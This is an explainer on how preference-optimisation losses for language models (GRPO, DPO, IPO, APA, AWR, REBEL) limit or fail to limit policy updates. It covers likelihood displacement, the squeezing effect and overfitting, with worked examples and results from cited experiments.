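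This does little damage when the rewards are win rates. The wins in a group always add up to the same total, so one response can gain wins only if others lose them, and GRPO only strengthens this reward by a factor of *G*/(*G* − 1). But a full ranking of eight responses always produces the same win rates, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so the best response gets an advantage of 1.53 whether it was much better than the rest or only slightly better.

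GRPO weakens a diversity bonus much more. In a group of two good responses that differ from each other, both get the bonus, so their scores stay equal and their advantages are zero, as they would be if the responses were identical. GRPO gives a pairwise bonus none of its proper weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four, and less than half in groups of any size.

Gao and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model with survey questions, rewarding it for matching the distribution of answers from people in a given country. With two responses per question, GRPO converged on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. With division by the standard deviation, the error was 0.51. Their correction, Team-GRPO, lowered the error to 0.08 by crediting each response with the change it makes to the group's reward.

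A second experiment multiplied a learned reward model's quality score by a diversity bonus. With groups of two and no division, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. GRPO scored higher on the quality of a single response (9.04 compared with 8.51), as would be expected if the diversity bonus had dropped out of the update.

Clipping doesn't correct a mistaken objective of this kind. At a policy where the average unclipped update is zero, the ratios stay at 1 and the clip never acts, so the clipped and unclipped methods share the same end points. Gao and colleagues checked this on small problems with four possible answers, where they could calculate the average update exactly. Early in training, the clip affected 54% to 100% of samples, depending on the setup, yet every run ended where the unclipped version did. When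 they used random samples and took eight steps on each batch, the total difference between the final and predicted probabilities was at most 0.074. By the same measure, the end points of GRPO and Team-GRPO were 0.50 to 1.10 apart. Language-model training usually stops well before such an end point, so the path training takes still matters in practice.

Unlike the clip, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changed where training settled. In the four-answer problem with a diversity bonus and groups of four, GRPO settled on a probability of 0.875 for the best answer without the division and 0.69 with it. The 9-billion-parameter model, trained on the same problem with the division, ended at 0.695.

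## How does DPO's loss limit itself, and when does that fail?

DPO's only built-in limit on updates is the shape of its loss, since it has no clip and no advantages to normalise. The loss depends on a preference pair's margin, which is the preferred response's log-probability gain over the reference model minus the rejected response's gain. The gradient shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses.

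### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that PPO pursues when it uses a reference penalty. For a given prompt, the policy π should maximise

E[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for response *y*. Now define a new distribution

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

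where *Z* is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

*Z* does not depend on π, so the best policy is π\*, which makes the KL divergence zero. One extra point of reward makes a response about 22,000 times more likely relative to another when β is 0.1, but only 2.7 times more likely when β is 1.

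Nobody can compute *Z*, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the reward can be written as

*r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*,

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The term β log *Z* is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that a judge prefers *y*_w to *y*_l is therefore σ(β*m*), where the margin *m* is

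log(π\*(*y*_w)/π_ref(*y*_w)) − log(π\*(*y*_l)/π_ref(*y*_l)).

DPO puts the model being trained in place of π\* and minimises −log σ(β*m*). The quantity β log(π/π_ref) then acts as an implicit reward.

This derivation describes the best possible policy, not how training reaches it. It also assumes that the preference data determine the reward of every response, but a real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses. DPO never measures the KL divergence from the reference model during training.

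### How the weight fades

Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both parts of the gradient have the same weight, βσ(−β*m*). For β = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

| Margin | Implied preference probability | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.12 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.0007 |

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.050. The margin adds up over whole responses, so small changes per token can make it large. If both responses have 200 tokens, an average log-probability gain of 0.05 per preferred token and an equal loss per rejected token produce a margin of 20.

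The gradient weight approaches zero only for pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly, and it approaches its maximum, β, for badly misranked pairs. *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) instead gives the weight as βσ(*m*)(1 − σ(*m*)), which never exceeds β/4 and approaches zero for large margins of either sign. That formula is proportional to the loss's curvature, not its gradient. If it were the gradient weight, DPO would learn almost nothing from the pairs it ranks worst.

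Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without the weight can cause the model to degenerate. Negative preference optimisation, a method for deliberate forgetting, applies a similar fading weight only to unwanted responses.

The weight depends on how far the two responses' probabilities have moved from their reference values, not on the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 1,000 times likelier than the preferred one. At a margin of 5, the weight has begun to fall, but the rejected response is still about 7 times likelier. Or suppose another model wrote the rejected response, and both the policy and the reference give it a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰. If the preferred response's probability hasn't changed either, the margin is 0 and the pair gets the full starting weight, even though the policy would practically never produce the rejected response.

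### Both responses can become less likely

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out when a DPO step lowers the preferred response's probability. Let *g*_w and *g*_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. After one small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

preferred: ‖*g*_w‖² − *g*_w·*g*_l

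rejected: *g*_w·*g*_l − ‖*g*_l‖².

The dot product *g*_w·*g*_l is large when the parameter changes that raise one response's probability also raise the other's. If *g*_w has length 1, *g*_l has length 3, and their dot product is 1.5, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the rejected one's by −7.5. Both responses become less likely, but the margin grows by 7. The change in the margin is proportional to ‖*g*_w − *g*_l‖², which cannot be negative.

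The gap between the plain probabilities can narrow, although Jian and colleagues also claim that it can only widen. If the two probabilities in this example are 0.5 and 0.01, the gap narrows because the preferred response loses 0.25 of a unit and the rejected one loses only 0.075.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. Earlier work had attributed this to limited model capacity or to responses with many tokens. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used one-word responses and trained on a single prompt. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After one epoch of supervised training on the preferred words, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times. The table gives average probabilities before training and after the largest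 fall.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred word's probability | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Other forms of "no", "Yes" |

Unlike a shift from "Yes" to "yes", which is harmless, a shift from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. These reversals tended to happen when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings.

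A language model computes all its logits from one hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by taking that vector's dot product with a vector for each token. Training therefore can't adjust each token's logit separately. If it could, the preferred token's logit would always rise. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose one coordinate represents agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector by −1 − (−2) = +1 along that coordinate. The logit of "Yes" rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2. The logit of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", which reduces the loss, but the logit of "Yes" has risen relative to both.

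For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. They add up the hidden vectors across each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. In two widely used preference datasets, CHES identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

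They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by DPO to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Lambert considers the practical effect of displacement poorly understood, but this experiment shows it can be severe on a real preference task.

### Where the lost probability goes

DPO also moves probability to the wrong place through what Ren and Sutherland, in their 2024 work on learning dynamics, call the "squeezing effect." When DPO lowers the probability of an already unlikely response, most of that probability goes to whatever output was already most likely under the model.

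The effect comes from how logits become probabilities. At the position where two responses first differ, DPO raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's. After that, the rejected response's tokens follow text that the preferred response doesn't contain, so there is no preferred token to raise at those positions. Lowering the log-probability of a token with probability π changes its logit by −(1 − π) and raises each other token's logit by that other token's probability. The table shows how one such step, which lowers token D, changes the logits.

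| Token | Before | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.14 | +0.14 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Token D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but A's rises by 0.09, and most of that comes from B and C. Repeated steps keep narrowing the distribution.

This matters because it also affects text that the policy does write. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives Ren and Sutherland's formula for how a training step on one prompt changes the model's predictions on another. The change is the learning rate times three factors: the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, a matrix that measures how much the two prompts' logits depend on the same parameters, and a matrix that converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The narrowing spreads more between prompts whose logits depend more on the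 same parameters.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in models that take images as well as text to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. It argues that DPO's weight often doesn't suppress their gradient enough. This fits the e⁻⁴⁰⁰ example above, where a response the policy would never generate still had full weight. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same kind of analysis to GRPO and defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

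Jian and colleagues tested where DPO moves probability, using the question "11 × 12 = ?". From 500 answers by a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they took five likely correct ones as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely output. DPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted output more likely. The squeezing effect predicts this result, though one arithmetic question is slim evidence.

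### Does the rejected response's gradient explode?

The gradient of a rejected response's log-probability can grow while the weight hardly changes. Suppose a rejected token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while the preferred token's stays the same. The margin rises to 2.2, but the weight falls only from 0.050 to 0.045. The gradient on the rejected token's logit is the weight times one minus the token's probability. It grows eightfold, from 0.005 to 0.040, because the weight saturates far too slowly to offset the drop in probability.

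In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) attribute three problems with DPO to a gradient that goes to infinity as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The three Ds of the title are a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, degradation into merely suppressing rejected responses, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the pairs.

That gradient is with respect to the probability, which training does not adjust directly. If the rejected token's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 and the preferred token's doesn't change, the gradient with respect to the rejected token's probability grows from 0.5 to 334, but the gradient with respect to its logit shrinks from 0.045 to 0.033. The appendix of *3D-Properties* also finds that the token-level gradients of the two responses have the same scale, and that DPO may not make the gradient numerically unstable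 for single tokens. So although the symptoms are real, an exploding gradient is not a convincing explanation for them.

Yan and colleagues reproduced the symptoms in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The probability of the preferred responses rose and then fell, and probability moved to two responses that appeared in no preference pair. They say this model exaggerates the effect because it trains on the same examples far more often than a real run does.

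They also trained a 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model on mathematics. For some preference pairs, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst after being given the standard solution, so these preferences were close to a correctness check. For other pairs, the preferred answer was the dataset's solution, or another model wrote the rejected answer. The table shows the change in average log-probability per token and the share of test answers that GPT-4 judged fully correct. Before this training, the model scored 44.5%.

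| Preferred answer from | Rejected answer from | Preferred | Rejected | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself | Model itself | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Model itself | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Model itself | Another model | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Another model | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

The best result came from the only setting in which both responses became less likely. A fall of 0.003 per token more than halves the probability of a 300-token response. So a rise or fall in the preferred response's probability does not by itself show whether training has gone well.

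Yan and colleagues attribute the ranking to how fast the rejected response's likelihood fell. It fell slowest in the best setting, but the other rows don't follow that pattern. The likelihood fell by similar amounts in the second and fourth rows, yet their scores differ by 2.4 points. It fell four times as far in the third row as in the second, yet their scores are almost the same. Training on the model's own answers looks helpful, but these runs don't show why.

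### With consistent labels, no margin is large enough

If 80% of judges prefer one response, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(β*m*) is 0.8, which means a margin *m* of 13.9 when β is 0.1. If 99% prefer it, that margin rises to 46. If all of them do, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it, whatever the value of β.

Most datasets hold a single label for each pair, so a large model can fit every pair as if the judges had been unanimous. β, which balances reward against the KL penalty in the original objective, then sets only how quickly the gradient fades, while the learning rate and the number of training steps determine how far the policy moves. In the second epoch of one of Yan and colleagues' mathematics runs, the model ranked 100% of its training pairs correctly and the loss was very small, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

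*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) credits the developers of identity preference optimisation (IPO) with the criticism that DPO weakens the KL term's effect when it fits near-unanimous preferences. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that dropping the separate reward model removed an important source of regularisation. A fitted reward model normally gives finite scores, which a KL penalty can balance.

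### What the weight does over a whole run

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, studied how training steps in DPO and PPO affect the finished model's answers. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs, and had the finished model answer questions from a separate set. They then calculated whether a training step at earlier checkpoints would have made those answers more or less likely.

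DPO's updates moved the model towards the final answers throughout training. Early on, most of this movement came from raising the probability of preferred responses (positive learning), while lowering the probability of rejected ones (negative learning) moved the model away from the final answers. Negative learning began to move the model towards them from about step 3,500, and positive learning began to move it away after about step 5,500. The two parts had gradients of the same order of magnitude throughout, which is further evidence against the exploding-gradient explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that positive learning eventually overfits to the preferred responses, while negative learning moves probability to other likely responses through the squeezing effect.

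They also sorted the pairs into thirds by weight. The heaviest third did not consistently contribute most to the final answers, so they conclude that the weight is a poor reward signal and mainly acts as a regulariser, reducing the influence of pairs the model has already learned. The formula supports this reading, but the measurements support it less strongly because they compare each step with the same run's final answers, which may not be good. The main ablations removed positive or negative learning rather than the weight.

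In those ablations, dropping negative learning for the first 3,000 steps, or positive learning after step 6,000, lowered the win rate or made training unstable, even though the dropped part had pulled against the final answers. Wang and colleagues also tried emphasising positive learning early and negative learning later. This helped at some settings, but in two of the three schedules they plotted, performance fell noticeably once negative learning dominated.

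PPO behaved differently with the same model and data. On average, its steps moved very slightly away from the final answers, as one would expect from a method that keeps exploring. Positive learning moved towards them throughout, but negative learning kept offsetting it. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding, from training with verifiable rewards, that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

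Wang and colleagues next sorted PPO's tokens by the absolute size of their advantages. The top third had mostly negative advantages, and removing it lowered the win rate. The middle third had mostly positive advantages, and removing it made training unstable. Reducing the top third's weight worked better than reducing the middle third's. Occasionally weakening negative learning also improved the win rate, but only when the weakening was brief and very slight.

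### Giving the margin a finite target

Label smoothing and IPO both address the infinite-margin problem. Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε and mixes in the loss for the reversed pair with weight ε. The gradient weight becomes β(σ(−β*m*) − ε), which reaches zero at a finite margin and then turns negative. With β and ε both at 0.1, it reaches zero at a margin of 22. Because label smoothing treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, it limits learning from clear preferences as much as from accidental ones.

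IPO changes the objective itself. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* describes it, the policy maximises the probability that its response beats one from a fixed policy, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward is bounded. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts this with DPO, whose unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term. The resulting loss is

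(*m* − 1/(2τ))².

We can check the target with an example in which the fixed policy produces two responses equally often. If one is always preferred to the other, its win rate against a response drawn at random from that policy is 75%, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and the other's is 25%. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(win rate/τ), so the margin is 0.5/τ, or 5 when τ is 0.1.

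The next table compares the gradient weights, with β, ε and τ all set to 0.1. A positive weight increases the margin and a negative one reduces it. The learning rate can compensate for the difference in scale between IPO and the others, so the pattern within each column matters more than the size of the numbers.

| Margin | DPO | Label smoothing | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 50 |
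| 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.002 | −30 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −0.009 | −90 |

IPO's weight has no upper limit. A pair at −20 gets five times the weight of one at 0, compared with 1.8 times under DPO, so a few mislabelled pairs can have a large influence. IPO can also stop too soon. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can remain in the wrong order at zero loss if the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough. With τ at 0.1, reaching the target margin raises the preferred response's relative probability by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A rejected response that started 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one would still be about 7 times as likely at zero loss.

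Neither repair stops both responses from becoming less likely, because the repaired losses still depend only on the margin. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* makes this point about IPO, and Razin and colleagues still observed displacement when they replaced DPO with IPO in their one-word experiments. On Yan and colleagues' main mathematics test, IPO scored 30.0% and DPO 29.9%, a difference of two problems in 2,000. DPO did better than IPO at writing poems that follow strict formal rules.

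### Keeping the preferred response likely

Adding a likelihood term, −γ log π(*y*_w), to the loss counters displacement directly. The preferred response then always gets an upward push of strength γ, however small DPO's weight becomes. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 3, DPO changed the preferred response's log-probability by −0.5 times that weight. At a weight of 0.05, a γ above 0.025 would reverse the fall.

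The drawback is that the term rewards imitating the preferred responses, including their faults. If γ is too large, training becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the term prevented damage less effectively than removing the pairs with high CHES scores. Removing pairs reduces the training data and requires computation for scoring, but it takes out pairs with similar responses before they can do harm.

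Yan and colleagues propose Flex-DPO, which gives the rejected response a smaller coefficient than the preferred one. For poems, performance peaked with coefficients of 0.08 for the rejected response and 0.1 for the preferred one, and fell when the smaller coefficient was reduced further. With the coefficient that worked best for poems, Flex-DPO scored 30.1% on the main mathematics test, compared with 29.9% for DPO. The method therefore adds a setting that needs tuning for each task, but the gain is too small to rely on.

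Stable Preference Optimization, from Jian and colleagues, combines DPO with supervised fine-tuning in a bilevel problem, where one optimisation sits inside another. The model's main weights handle supervised learning, and a small set of added weights handles preferences. Before each update, the algorithm takes several supervised steps on a temporary copy of the main weights to estimate the lowest supervised loss it could reach. It then penalises the model when its supervised loss exceeds this estimate. It also adds a penalty when the rejected response's gradient is longer than the preferred one's.

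Jian and colleagues' inequalities imply that keeping the preferred response's gradient longer than the rejected one's guarantees that the preferred response's probability rises, but not that the rejected one's falls. This contradicts their description of the gradient penalty as a safeguard against raising the rejected response's probability.

They tested the method on the word problems of GSM8K.

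| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| Supervised, then Stable Preference Optimization | 49.3% | 54.4% |

DPO undid all the gains of supervised training in the smaller model, and the new method improved on them. But the new method also continues supervised training and the DPO baseline does not, so the comparison doesn't show that the bilevel design is necessary. A plain likelihood term might account for much of the gain. The method also requires several extra gradient steps per update and a temporary copy of the main weights, and it adds several settings to tune.

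### Penalising large increases more heavily

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to a fixed dataset. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, adds a second penalty based on the average squared distance of *z* from 1, where *z* = π/π_ref is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties replaces log *z* with *z* + log *z*.

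This changes little when a response becomes less likely, because *z* is then close to zero, but it changes a great deal when a response becomes more likely. Suppose β is 0.1, the rejected response stays at its reference probability, and the preferred one becomes 100 times more likely. DPO's weight on the preferred response's gradient falls only from 0.050 to 0.039, while the chi-squared version's weight falls from 0.1 to about 0.0003.

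Huang and colleagues prove that the number of preference pairs their method needs depends on how well the data cover the one policy it is compared against, rather than every policy that training might reach. However, the method also limits useful changes much more tightly. A 100-fold increase in the probability of a 500-token response averages only about 1% per token, so a developer may need a much smaller β for long responses. The method also doesn't prevent the probability of the rejected response from falling without limit.

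### Logs that reveal a failure

Likelihood displacement can occur even while the loss falls, the margin grows and the model ranks pairs with high accuracy. The most useful values to log are the separate log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Many training programs also log the two implicit rewards, each of which is β times the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model.

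Suppose β is 0.1, and the preferred and rejected responses have implicit rewards of +1 and −1 in one pair and −1 and −3 in another. Both pairs have a log-ratio margin of 20, so their loss is the same. But compared with the reference model, the preferred response has become about 22,000 times more likely in the first pair and about 22,000 times less likely in the second.

Yan and colleagues' best run shows that a slight fall in both log-probabilities can be harmless, so developers also need to check which responses have become more likely. They can track the log-probability of the reference model's most likely answer to each prompt, which squeezing would raise. They can also sample new responses during training and measure the behaviour they care about. In the refusal experiment, measuring the refusal rate on new prompts would have shown the damage directly.

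Logging the same quantities on held-out pairs helps distinguish learning from overfitting. If margins keep growing on the training pairs but not on the held-out ones, the model is probably memorising labels. Gradient norms are also worth recording. Wang and colleagues found that extreme gradients were rare in both DPO and PPO but usually pushed strongly against the final answers. This is a good reason to keep gradient-norm clipping on.

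## Do losses that regress onto advantages limit updates better?

Regression losses give each sampled token or response a finite target for its probability and pull the policy back if it overshoots. PPO's clipping stops pushing the policy further but does not pull it back, and DPO's loss keeps pushing with decreasing strength. Regression therefore sets a more complete limit in theory, but that limit depends on the quality of the advantage estimates and the coefficient that scales them. The experiments do not consistently show that the policy moves less.

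### A finite target for each token

The target comes from the same penalised objective as DPO's, applied to one token at a time, with the advantage *A*(*a*) of choosing token *a* in place of the reward. The best policy is again π\*(*a*) = π_ref(*a*) exp(*A*(*a*)/β) / *Z*, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log(π\*(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)) = *A*(*a*)/β − log *Z*.

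Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, drop the last term by setting *Z* to 1. Their method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), minimises

( log(π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)) − *A*(*a*)/β )²,

averaged over tokens sampled from the old policy. Because the reference policy stays fixed, the target limits drift rather than step size.

With an advantage of 0.5 and a β of 1, the target ratio is exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The table shows the weight on the gradient of the token's log-probability under three losses. The old and reference policies are the same, as they are in the first round, and the weights leave out the factor of 2 from APA's square. PPO has an ε of 0.2. For DPO, β is 1, the token is the preferred response, and the rejected response keeps its reference probability.

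| Ratio | PPO | DPO | APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 1.65 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.60 |

All three losses start with the same upward push on the token's probability. PPO's push becomes zero once the ratio passes 1.2, while DPO's shrinks but never reverses. APA's reaches zero at a ratio of 1.65 and then reverses, which lowers the token's probability again.

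Tokens with negative advantages also have finite targets. A token with an advantage of −0.5 has a target ratio of 0.61, so APA lowers its probability by about 39% and raises it again if it falls further. This directly limits how far training lowers a token's probability, which can otherwise keep falling for as long as the token gets bad scores.

### What happens without the normalising term

Suppose the reference policy gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. With a β of 1, APA's target probabilities are 0.82 and 0.30, which add up to 1.13, so no policy can reach both. The policy with the lowest loss gives A a probability of about 0.71, whereas the exact solution, which includes *Z*, gives 0.73. The error from leaving out *Z* is small here and makes the update slightly more cautious.

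The error grows quickly as β shrinks. Zhu and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in most of their experiments, and at that value an advantage of 0.5 gives a target ratio of 148. Any token that started with a probability above 0.007 then has a target probability above 1, which it can never reach, so its gradient never reverses. When β is 1, the same advantage causes this problem only for tokens that started above 0.61.

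Zhu and colleagues argue that advantages divided by β are usually small compared with the log-probabilities, which would put *Z* close to 1. They add that the squared loss fell very slowly because the learning rate was only 0.000008, so the policy was changing slowly anyway. If that is right, the policy probably stayed well short of many of its targets, and much of the limit on its updates came from the low learning rate.

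### Weighting samples by their advantages

Despite its name, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Peng and colleagues published in 2019, raises the log-probability of every sampled token rather than fitting the log-ratio to a target. It weights each token by exp(*A*/β), so when β is 1, advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 give weights of 1.65 and 0.61. The weights are never negative, so a token with a low advantage loses probability only when better ones gain more.

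Because AWR maximises a weighted likelihood, its solution is a valid distribution without a normalising term. In the two-token example, one full round raises A's probability to 0.73. But AWR measures each change from the latest policy, so the target moves every round. With the same rewards, the probability rises to 0.88 in the second round and 0.95 in the third. APA always measures from the initial policy, so A's probability stays near 0.73.

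The exponential also makes AWR sensitive to β. When β is 0.1, the two weights are 148 and 0.007, so a few high-advantage tokens dominate the gradient. Zhu and colleagues found that this setting made AWR's loss explode, so they used a β of 1 for AWR.

Advantage-leftover-lunch RL (A-LoL), which Baheti and colleagues also published in 2023, applies advantage weighting to fixed datasets. It treats a whole response as a single action and trains only on responses with a positive estimated advantage. This removes negative learning but also discards any useful information in the worse responses.

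Regression onto a target works less well with fixed data. When Zhu and colleagues trained on stored responses instead of new ones, APA did worse than AWR. APA's loss sets targets only for tokens in the dataset, not for other tokens that the policy may now prefer. Neither method did much better than supervised fine-tuning in that setting.

### APA against PPO

Zhu and colleagues compared APA, PPO and AWR using learned reward models. They trained Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, with three random seeds. They reported reward and KL divergence only as curves. For the same amount of data, APA reached the highest reward at all three sizes. PPO's reward began to fall partway through training for the two smaller models, while APA and AWR remained stable. APA's KL divergence from the initial model was similar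 to PPO's or lower, except at 6 billion parameters, where PPO's was slightly lower.

They also trained LLaMA-7B on questions and answers from StackExchange, with user votes as the preferences. When they adjusted the methods to reach similar KL divergences, APA reached a higher reward faster than PPO or AWR. AWR was somewhat unstable at every setting they tried. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, APA's answers beat those of both PPO and the supervised model.

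The PPO runs that Zhu and colleagues compared with APA used an adaptive reference penalty, whose coefficient changes with how far the policy has drifted. In a 125-million-parameter run, the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward, and the reward dropped. When they removed the penalty, PPO reached a higher reward than APA, though with a much larger KL divergence and still with some instability. PPO's failures therefore came at least partly from the adaptive penalty, so they are weak evidence that regression is more stable than clipping.

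APA was later used to train Starling-LM-7B-alpha, an open chat model. The best-known squared-loss methods since then keep APA's finite target but drop its value network, and they usually measure the log-ratio relative to the latest policy.

### Regressing onto the difference between two rewards

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, avoid the normalising term by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Their method minimises

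( β(Δ(*y*) − Δ(*y*′)) − (*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)) )²,

where Δ(*y*) is log(π(*y*)/π_old(*y*)) for the whole response. Log *Z* is the same for both responses, so it cancels, as it does in DPO.

Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the size of the reward difference. With a β of 1, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give a target difference of 0.8, which multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by 2.2. Rewards of 0.501 and 0.499 give a target of 0.002, so the relative probability barely changes, whereas GRPO would give both pairs equally large advantages. IPO also uses a squared loss, but with the same target for every pair.

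If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 1, and the policy fits every possible pair exactly, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of 2.72 in either direction. This limit would cover the whole distribution, including responses that nobody sampled. But training fits only sampled pairs, and Gao and colleagues accept that the fit will almost certainly not be accurate for every response. As with DPO, both responses in a pair can also become less likely without increasing the loss. New samples in the next round would at least show where the lost probability had gone.

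The target also does not limit the first gradient step of each round, because both log-ratios are then zero and the gradient is the same as that of RLOO with two responses, up to a constant factor. Like PPO's clip, REBEL's target limits updates only when a developer takes several steps on each batch.

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL by training Pythia models to summarise forum posts, with learned reward models scoring the summaries. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human ones, and the researchers averaged the results over three seeds. Like REBEL, the iterative DPO baseline samples new pairs in each round, but it uses only which response scored higher.

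| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 29.7 |
| 1.4 billion | PPO | 51.7% | 29.3 |
| 1.4 billion | REBEL | 55.1% | 32.6 |
| 2.8 billion | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| 2.8 billion | PPO | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| 2.8 billion | REBEL | 70.2% | 29.0 |

REBEL won more comparisons than PPO but also drifted further, by 11% for the smaller model and 7% for the larger one. Some of its lead may come from the extra drift. The comparison with iterative DPO has fewer confounds because only the loss and the labels differ. REBEL led iterative DPO by 7 to 8 points, which suggests that regressing onto the reward difference makes better use of the same kind of data. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL's win rate was 78.1%, almost the same as published figures for PPO (77.6%) and RLOO with four responses (77.9%).

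Another experiment compared REBEL with APA by using REBEL to train OpenChat-3.5 with the same reward model and prompts as Starling-LM-7B-alpha, which was trained with APA. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, OpenChat-3.5 scored 7.69, Starling 7.43 and the REBEL model 8.06. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the REBEL model had a higher length-adjusted win rate than Starling (17.3% compared with 14.7%) but a lower raw win rate (12.8% compared with 14.2%).

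Limiting the policy update in each round does not limit the total change over several rounds. In a later experiment, Gao and colleagues ran three rounds of REBEL on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each covering the whole prompt set. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the model scored 22.3 before training, 34.5 after the first round, 30.4 after the second and 30.0 after the third. They suspect the model overfit to the prompts.

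### The Kimi objective

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, trace another version of the squared loss to Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2, two models that Moonshot AI described in 2025. It minimises

( βΔ(*y*) − (*r*(*y*) − *r̄*) )²,

where *r̄* is the average reward of responses to the same prompt. This resembles APA's loss, but it applies to whole responses and measures the change from the latest policy.

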